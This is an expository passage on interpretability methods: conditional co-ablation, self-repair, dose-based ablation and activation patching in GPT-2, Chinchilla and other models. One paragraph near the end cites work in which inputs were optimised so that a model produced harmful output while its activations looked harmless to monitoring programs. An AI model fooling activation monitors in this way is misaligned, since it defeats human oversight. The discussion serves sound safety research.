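The number of possible interactions doubles with every additional head. Conditional co-ablation avoids computing them one by one by starting from a set that the researcher already considers important, the primary set $S$, and looking for heads whose effect grows once $S$ is gone. For the name movers, the procedure in GPT-2 small is:

1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and store the logits for the next word, $z_0$.
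2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone, which gives logits $z_u$ for head $u$.
3. Ablate the three name movers together, which gives new reference logits $z_S$.
4. Ablate each of the 141 heads in addition to the name movers, which gives $z_{S \cup u}$.
5. Rank the heads by the size of their second effect minus the size of their first:

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u).$$

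The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much a change in the logits matters. For a change $v_i$ in the logit of each token $i$, and with $p_i$ the token's probability in the intact model, it is the variance of the changes,

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit gives 0, as it should. Changes to words that the model considers very unlikely count for little. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't require the researcher to know the right answer.

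A head scores near 0 if it is irrelevant in both states or equally important in both, and scores high only if it becomes more important. In the network with the maximum, removing $b$ changes nothing while $a$ is present but lowers $y$ by 1 once $a$ is gone. This increase in effect is the same if $b$ was active from the start, so the method finds components that can replace the primary set but does not show that they were inactive beforehand.

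*Conditional Co-Ablation* justifies the second scan with a proof by example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and let a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ both have activation 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \bigl[q + (1 - q)\,b\bigr]\,w,$$

where $w$ is some change to the logits and $n$ does not appear at all. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. The two heads have the same activation, both have a gradient of 0, and ablating either has no effect, so any score that uses only these three quantities must rate them equally. When $q = 0$, the bracket equals $b$, and ablating the backup removes $w$ while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

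The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup, but real backups are partly active. It also leaves out the head's weights, what the head attends to and which other heads are active at the same time. Any of these could distinguish $b$ from $n$ without an ablation.

A second result connects the method to interactions. The extra effect of $u$ after the removal of $S$ is $\Delta(S \cup u) - \Delta(S)$, where $\Delta$ now stands for the change in all the logits. If we write both terms as sums of interactions, every interaction without $u$ appears in both and cancels. Subtracting the effect that $u$ has alone leaves

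$$\Delta(S \cup u) - \Delta(S) - \Delta(u) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup u}.$$

With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three that link $u$ to one name mover, three that link it to two, and one that links it to all three. Conditional co-ablation measures their total in 283 runs over the prompts, not counting the intact one. Measuring the three pairwise terms separately takes 567 runs and leaves out the other four. But because conditional co-ablation gives only the total, large terms of opposite sign can cancel unnoticed.

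### How well it finds the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests the ranking against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues named. Its main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. The AUC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 |
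| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removal of the name movers | 0.758 |
| How closely the head's activity follows the name movers' | 0.93 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |

Ranking heads by their second effect alone gives 0.758, so subtracting the first effect is worth the extra runs. But two scores that need no ablation do about as well as conditional co-ablation. One uses the name movers as its reference point, and the other uses knowledge of the task.

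An AUC of 0.941 also leaves room for a few of the 133 other heads to rank above the backups. The top eight places contain four of the eight backups, and the top twenty contain six, compared with about one expected by chance.

The strongest control replaced the name movers with other heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the task and changed the logits. When these sets were used as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore responds to which heads are removed and not just to how much the model is disrupted.

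Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which makes the test less convincing because it favours any method that does the same. To address this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses only the intact model to make a second list of heads that attend to and copy the right name but contribute little. The list has five heads, three of them among the original eight. The method's AUC on this list is 0.983, compared with 0.955 for the score that tracks joint activity with the name movers.

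Another test removed the name movers together with the method's top eight heads, then compared the logit difference on each prompt with its value after removing the name movers and the named backups. The average gap was 0.99, a small advantage over the 1.24 for eight random heads. The advantage was larger on the full output distribution, where the KL divergence was 0.17, against 0.47 for the random heads.

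### Other behaviours and models

No other model has a list of known backups, so the tests elsewhere are indirect. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* used four primary sets, including the induction heads and the S-inhibition heads, with three kinds of prompt each. After removing the primary set, it froze each remaining head at its normal output, so that the head could not respond to the removal, and counted any further loss as repair by that head. This loss correlated positively with the score in 11 of the 12 settings, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.12.

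The test on eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, used a simpler behaviour, predicting the second half of a random sequence that repeats. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads. In all eight models, removing them along with the ten highest-scoring heads did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing them along with ten random heads. In five of the eight, it also did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads.

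The best gradient-based score from the earlier comparison had a slightly higher average factor than conditional co-ablation, 6.86 against 6.70. Without Qwen2.5-7B, whose factor was 22.5, the average for conditional co-ablation falls to 3.55. The test also favors heads that are important in the intact model, because it measures total damage rather than growth. It shows that the method selects heads that matter, but not that these models have backups like those in GPT-2 small.

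### Too many sets to try

The method needs a primary set but gives no way to choose one. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. The 26 heads of the circuit alone have about 67 million subsets, too many for Wang and colleagues to test exhaustively. They were testing whether the circuit was complete, meaning that removing any group of its heads hurts the circuit and the whole model equally. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads produced only small discrepancies between the two. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible, found groups with discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These groups mixed heads from several classes, for example 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, and would have been hard to guess from the heads' roles.

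Conditional co-ablation works better with an incomplete primary set than with a contaminated one. The AUC was still 0.94 when the set contained only one of the three name movers. When it contained all three plus heads from outside the circuit, the AUC fell to 0.92 with one outside head and 0.74 with four. A researcher who starts from a poor guess at the primary set therefore gets a poor list of backups, and the scores do not show that anything is wrong.

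### Damage that is not redundancy

Removing more components also takes the network further from the states it reached in training, and the resulting damage can be mistaken for evidence that the components back each other up. Wang and colleagues could ablate any MLP layer after the first without much harm, but ablating all eleven together gave a logit difference of −1.1. The layers may back each other up, each may contribute a little, or the later heads may fail because so much is missing from the residual stream. The joint ablation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

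Researchers can directly check one such distortion, the rescaling by layer normalisation. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the divisors at their values from the intact run, the backups' effects still grew about 81% as much, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Most of the growth therefore does not come from rescaling.

The distortion is a more serious possibility in one study of an image model. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) intervened at layer 8 of the small version of DINOv2 with four register tokens. Replacing one register with its mean lowered the cosine similarity between the normal and altered representations by only about 0.01. Replacing a second register as well lowered it to about 0.50. Varma and colleagues conclude that the registers share a task and that the model can do without one of the four but not two.

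This is hard to reconcile with the results of Parodi and colleagues. When they replaced all four registers of the small DINOv2 model with their means, the patch features kept a similarity of 0.959. Zeroing the registers lowered it to 0.605, which is much closer to what Varma and colleagues saw after replacing two registers. Their replacement may therefore have had much the same effect as zeroing.

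They also decomposed the registers' activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Removing the five most active features lowered the similarity by 48%, and removing five of the least active lowered it by 47%. The damage hardly depended on which features they removed, as one would expect if it came from abnormal input. If the model needed the content of at least three registers, giving it the registers of other images should also have caused damage, but Parodi and colleagues found that it did not.

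## Measuring how a network compensates for an ablation

Ablating components together can show which ones compensate for one another, as the name movers and their backups do. Researchers measure how much the rest of the network compensates for an ablation by comparing the component's direct effect with its total effect.

### The gap between direct and total effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two effects:

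$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE.$$

Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$, where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to this logit, and an ablation removes all of that effect but lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the network compensated for 60% of the lost direct effect.

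Self-repair can also be negative. If a head lowers the correct token's logit, removing the head should raise that logit, and later components compensate by pulling it back down. If the head instead raises the logit, negative self-repair means that removing it makes later components work worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

The measure suits only heads that write directly to the answer. A head that works through later components has a direct effect near zero, so ablating it causes almost no direct loss to repair, even if the network has many substitutes for it.

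### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* gave the phenomenon its best-known name, after the monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, using 15 for each ablation. They then recorded the logit of the word the intact model had ranked first.

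For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, and except in the late layers the two were poorly correlated. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

McGrath and colleagues then compared every layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. When they removed attention layer 18 of 32, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the score of the leading word, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These layers lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the word was gone. The earlier the ablated layer was, the more of the response came from attention, and after ablations of layer 23 nearly all of it came from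 the MLPs.

In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation between prompts.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed backup components because it was trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy. But Chinchilla also compensates for ablations, and Google DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it may add to it in other models. It is unclear why networks learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use, since this seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues guess that training occasionally breaks components, which would make backups useful during training, but they have no evidence for this.

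### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, and ablating a whole layer is a large intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For most of the models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

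Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. The repair was very noisy and incomplete, usually leaving a small but noticeable loss. For a single head in Pythia-410M, it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head had contributed on others, where the model scored the right word higher without the head. Another head often had a substantial direct effect, but this did not correlate clearly with how much ablating it hurt the model's performance. Removing single heads did not give cleaner results than removing layers, contrary to what Rushing and Nanda had hoped.

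### Repair by rescaling

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. (Pythia models run the attention and the MLP of a layer side by side.) Only the final normalisation is left to respond. If $S$ is its divisor before the ablation and $S'$ its divisor afterwards, then for such a head

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

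A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it reduces the stream's norm and shrinks the normalization divisor from $S$ to $S'$. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. Rescaling the existing logit adds 0.2 and losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, even though no other component has changed its output.

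Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, again on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

They estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This figure is rough because rescaling exceeded the head's whole direct effect on many tokens. The raw percentages were too extreme to interpret, so they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. They note that the result could also mean that rescaling exceeds the direct effect on about 30% of tokens. Elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If the network repaired half of a direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the repair.

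### Erasure that stops

Suppose a head adds $x$ to the logit of the right word, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and count the $0.7x$ difference between the head's contribution and the drop in the logit as self-repair.

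To find such neurons, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer and measured how each neuron's contribution in that layer changed. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most on a given token had usually been lowering the score of the correct next token, and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons had large effects. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

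The neurons that contributed most to the repair varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Picking the strongest neurons on each token after the fact also makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly, in directions that largely cancel, so the largest changes can add up to more than the layer's total repair.

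Attention heads can do the same thing. According to Rushing and Nanda, work by McDougall and colleagues (2023) on copy suppression partly explains the backup behaviour in the indirect object task. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the circuit for that task, lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. Once the name movers are gone, the head has less to suppress, so it subtracts less.

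### Every ablation as a dose

All of these experiments delete something and then look for what changed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu object that a deletion gives only one point on a response curve, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore changed the signal in steps.

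Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers scored each model by its margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. In every model, replacing the activations of one or two MLP neurons with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core.

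Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and $\Delta$ the partner's activation minus the statement's own. Any value $v$ that a researcher writes into the neuron then corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The normal activation has a dose of $+1$, the midpoint $0$, and the partner's activation $-1$.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, gives a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of $-2$ on the true statement, which goes further than a full swap, and $+2$ on the false statement, which is twice the normal signal. Zero ablation therefore pushes the model towards "false" in both cases instead of just removing the signal.

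Mean ablation has a similar problem when the two activations are close together, because $\Delta$ is then small and the dose is large. In the true-or-false task, the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. When Ahmad and colleagues applied the same calculation to GPT-2 small, mean ablation put head 9.9 outside the natural range of $-1$ to $+1$ on 8% of prompt pairs, and head 9.6 on 40%.

They then studied later parts of the four models, which they chose from the weights alone because they raise or lower words such as "true", "false" and "fake". Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were single directions that a head or MLP can write. To measure the contribution of a part $r$, they held the core at a given dose, replaced the part's activation with the one it has on the partner statement under the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict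 and a negative one opposes it. Within the natural range, they describe the contribution by a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the part contributes at dose 0 and $\gamma_r$, the gain, is how strongly it responds to the core.

For one neuron in Mistral's layer 31, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is $-0.39$ and the gain is $-0.40$. The line gives a contribution of about $-0.8$ in the intact model, $-0.4$ at the midpoint and $0$ at a full swap. A researcher who saw only the intact and swapped models would report that the neuron compensates for the core. On the dose account, the neuron opposes the core's signal throughout, and the swap reverses that signal.

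Of the 81 parts that the core could affect, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. The gain was negative in 52 of these, so their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. The other 16 passed the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues call the two groups counterweights and relays. The counts depend on how they selected the parts. They also say that all 68 respond linearly, but they tested only whether the slope differed from zero, not whether the response was linear.

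The evidence that the response is linear is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$ and used them to predict the contributions at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The predictions accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but interpolating between the neighbouring measurements gave only about a quarter of their squared error. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear within the natural range, and it levels off beyond a full swap.

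The weights also partly predict the size of the gains. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector that the core writes aligns with the weights through which each later part reads the residual stream, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the gain was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment doesn't predict the sign of the change, so it can't be used to distinguish parts that will compensate from parts that will weaken along with the core. It also correlates about equally well with a part's contribution in the intact model.

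In GPT-2 small, they changed the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Seven of the ten circuit heads in the two later layers passed a stricter test of linearity, which also limited how curved the response could be. All seven had negative gains, and five were backup name movers. The copy suppression head, 10.7, had the largest gain in magnitude, $-0.89$, seven times the next largest. Two other backups hardly responded.

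### Spare part or brake

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two explanations with a toy network, $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0. Under self-repair, $f = 0$ while $x = u$, and $f = u$ if anything changes $x$, so $y$ is always $u$. Ablating $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but the explanations differ in their other predictions.

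| | Backup switched on by damage | Constant opposition released by damage |
|---|---|---|
| Later part's contribution in the intact network | About zero | Negative |
| Response as the signal weakens gradually | Flat at first, then a rise | A proportional rise from the start |
| Response to a signal stronger than normal | None | More opposition |

The late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model and head 10.7 in GPT-2 small fit constant opposition well. So do the neurons in the true-or-false task whose contribution is negative in the intact model. The pretrained versions of all four models show the same pattern, so instruction tuning did not create it. Ahmad and colleagues used only doses of $+1$ and below, so they did not test the prediction about stronger signals.

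Some of these neurons ended up supporting the right verdict at large negative doses. A brake on the core would also do this, because at a negative dose the core pushes toward the wrong verdict, and opposing it helps the right one.

A negative gain does not always mean that a neuron opposes the right answer, however. For another Mistral neuron, in layer 24, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is $+0.095$ and the gain is $-0.093$. Its contribution rises from about 0 in the intact model to 0.1 at the midpoint and 0.2 at a full swap, as one would expect of a backup that takes over gradually. The straight lines are therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but not against backups in general.

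These results don't fully exclude sudden switches either. Each fit combines several hundred prompt pairs, so the average would rise smoothly even if a part switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out a part that is idle in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. Attention layer 20 in the Chinchilla model, whose contribution grew after the ablation of layer 18, may act more like a backup than a brake.

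Rushing and Nanda discuss a third possibility, which they call iterative inference. An early component outputs a signal that a task is needed, and the first head that can do the task does it and outputs a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, the second signal is absent and a later head does the task. In support, they report that the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, and start copying them when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One head in GPT-2 medium contributed less when they added its output to its input, as if the task were already complete. However, models do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token, though this observation is anecdotal.

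### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in a neuron's contribution. This isn't directly comparable to Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the two figures are shares of different things. Rescaling multiplies the whole output, and Rushing and Nanda counted all of that as repair, whereas Ahmad and colleagues counted only its effect on the contribution of one later neuron at a time. In Llama, for example, a full swap amplified everything by 2.3% on true statements. This changes the margin of 1.4 that survived the swap by about 0.03, but changes a neuron's contribution of $-0.04$ by only about 0.001.

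The interventions also differ. Deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, whereas a swap replaces its activation with another natural one, and a dose beyond a full swap inserts an even larger one. If the swap changes the activation by $d$, the stream is $h$ and the core writes along the vector $w$, the new squared length is

$$\|h + d\,w\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2d\,\langle h, w\rangle + d^2\|w\|^2.$$

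The middle term is negative because the inserted signal points against the stream, but the last term grows with the square of $d$, so a large enough $d$ lengthens the stream. On true statements in Qwen, the largest dose made normalisation shrink every contribution by 11%. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters after deletions and recommend holding the divisor fixed in those cases. Rushing and Nanda's choice of tokens probably raised their figure as well, because a head with a large direct effect is more likely to be aligned with the rest of the stream.

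### What compensation means for necessity

The two explanations have opposite implications for a claim that a component is necessary. The head in the example adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. If a backup supplied the missing 0.3, the head contributed 0.5 in the intact network and the ablation understates its role. If a later neuron was instead subtracting 0.3 in response to the head, the pair added 0.2 in the intact network. The ablation then correctly measures what the network gained from having the head, and the direct effect overstates that gain. Self-repair is 0.3 in both cases, so reporting it alone doesn't distinguish them. If the later component can be identified, checking its contribution in the intact run is an easy way to do so.

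Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit research is limited. Finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones, and the few important components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so partial repair rarely moves a component from one group to the other. They concede that it can misplace borderline components, and that repair may be complete on some narrow sets of prompts. This exception is serious because researchers usually study circuits on narrow sets of prompts. Repair was nearly complete on the indirect object prompts, where removing the three name movers did little harm. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, in which case ranking components by ablation would hide the ones researchers most want to find.

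Some AI safety researchers argue that self-repair shows that a network can realise one behaviour in many ways, much as philosophers of mind hold that different physical systems can realise the same mental state. They also cite experiments by Bailey and colleagues (2024), who optimised inputs so that a model produced harmful output while its activations looked harmless to the programs monitoring them. If a network has many causal routes to the same output, they say, finding one and blocking or watching it gives little assurance about what the network will do.

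Self-repair supports the warning from Joshi and colleagues against calling a set of components "the" mechanism, but it is weaker evidence of many routes than the argument needs. If the compensation comes from rescaling, or from later components no longer having the ablated output to erase, there is no second route. The behaviour survives because the original route was contributing less than its direct effect suggested. If a backup does take over, there may be few alternatives. In the Chinchilla examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution and the others hardly changed.

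## Copying activations between inputs: prompts, scores and direction

Activation patching can only reveal what differs between its two inputs, so the choice of the second input matters as much as the choice of component. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language of the text, and copying them from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would show which part of the model selects the fact to recall about the landmark.

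### Which name to change

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters for the sentence about Mary and John. They corrupted the prompt in several ways, including by adding random noise to the vector for a name. They then denoised each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn and averaged over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average effect of all heads. The table lists the heads they detected with the logit difference as the score.

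| Change to "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the second "John" | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary and John" becomes "Alice and Bob" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but no row contains more than 8 of its 26 heads. Changing the repeated name reveals three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Changing both earlier names reveals all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads.

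The circuit's structure explains the difference. In the prompt with Alice and Bob, restoring an S-inhibition head steers the name movers towards the first name, as in the original prompt. That name is now "Alice", so only a head that writes "Mary" itself can raise the score for "Mary". When the prompt still contains "Mary" and only the repeated name has changed, restoring an S-inhibition head supplies the missing steering and can raise the score.

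The pair in the first row changes both the name and its position, but a researcher can also choose a pair that changes only the name. Heimersheim and Nanda list one such corruption, "John and Mary went to the store; Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is still the name that comes first, but it is now a different name. A head that carries only the position has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has no effect.

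### What noise does to the model

Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt of the same length, but it gives the model vectors that did not occur in training. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs that this breaks the circuit. On intact prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on the first "John". Zhang and Nanda read this as disruption, but a working circuit that had only lost the information about who gave the drink would also divide its attention about evenly between the two names.

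Their other test is more convincing. Restoring the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference when the prompt was corrupted with a different name (a recovery of 1.04, where 1 is complete), but only half when it was corrupted with noise (0.49). Noise therefore damages more than the signal these heads carry. It also made head 0.10, which normally helps detect the repetition, look harmful under two of the three scores.

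The two corruptions' results differ more on another task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. With probability as the score, replacing "45" with "01" identified three heads, all known from earlier studies of the task, while noise identified seven, including only two of those three. The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can sometimes recover the right completion if the noise is only slightly weaker than usual.

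### Where a model recalls its facts

The best-known study to use noise is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that needs no second prompt. For the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt again, "The Space Needle is in downtown", with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors. The score is the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".

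Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at one token in one layer recovered at most 8.7 points, at the subject's last token in layer 15. Restoring an MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring an attention output up to 1.6. Restoration also had a strong effect in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there.

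Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLPs help produce the right answer. They restored the stream at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring higher layers still did, so early restorations needed the MLPs in between to have an effect. Freezing the attention layers instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model has learned about a subject while processing its last token, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

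Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of real facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". One prompt of each pair served as the corrupted version of the other. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. Recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 when the corruption was noise, but the peak hardly stood out when it was a second prompt. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

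Zhang and Nanda also restored several layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest recovery was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from restoring the same layers one at a time. Single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. This may be because restoring a whole group stops corrupted information from passing between its layers. The layers may also compute something together that none of them computes alone. In either case, the result belongs to the whole group, and a plot that assigns it to the middle layer is easy to misread.

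Even the finding about the subject's last token depends partly on the score. With real second prompts, the last token had 4.33 times the total effect of the subject's middle tokens when the score was probability, but 1.22 times when it was the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when the score was the logit difference.

These results don't refute the account of Meng and colleagues. Zhang and Nanda decline to call the noise results illusory, and they found that noise gave the flatter curve, by a factor of up to four, on addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The MLPs' involvement is still supported, but the claim that it concentrates in a narrow band of layers depends on a particular corruption, group size and score. Corrupting the subject with Li and Janson's fitted constants also shifted the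 recovery between layers in the same model.

Researchers still use causal tracing with noise, but the layers it identifies vary with the model version and the wording of the prompt. *Moir* (2026), a study of methods for changing facts in models, found the strongest effect in layer 8 of the base version of Qwen3 and in layer 14 of the instruction-tuned version. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a single fact through different wordings. The peak for "Paris" was in layer 12 after "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", in layer 16 after "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and in layer 20 after "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but the last two wordings do not mention a city, so the model may well have reached "Paris" by different steps for different wordings.

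### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Researchers can compute the recovery fraction, or normalised score, from quantities other than the logit difference, such as the probability of the right answer or the KL divergence from the clean run's output. A negative value means the patch moved the metric further from its clean value.

These choices can give very different results. Suppose only two next words are possible, so a logit difference of $d$ gives the correct word a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-d})$. In this example, the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The table shows the normalised score for four hypothetical patches.

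| Logit difference after the patch | Probability of the right word | Score by logit difference | Score by probability | Score by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −12.5% | −1.2% | −25% |
| −3 | 0.047 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 87.5% | 97% | 99.7% |

The first patch restores a harmful component and lowers the logit difference by a full point, but it lowers the probability only from 0.018 to 0.007, so the component is hard to detect by probability. This happened with head 11.10, one of the two heads that normally lower the score of the right name. In the prompts where Zhang and Nanda had changed the repeated name, "Mary" had an average probability of 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. A harmful head had to lower it by 2.7 points to count as detected, and head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2. When they replaced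 all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" was about 0.05% before any patch, and measuring probability missed both harmful heads, while the logit difference still revealed them.

Probability also exaggerates effects in the middle of its range. Adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability by 46 percentage points if the difference starts at −1, but by 1.5 points if it starts at 4. A component that always adds the same amount to the logit difference will therefore look important or trivial depending on what the other components have already contributed. Accuracy is worse in this respect because it attributes the whole effect to whichever component moves the answer over the threshold.

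A ratio can also exaggerate a patch's effect. An earlier study of arithmetic used a score that included the change in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced that study's very sharp peak and found that the tiny divisor caused it. If a patch raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, this ratio is 9, although the model still almost never gives the right answer.

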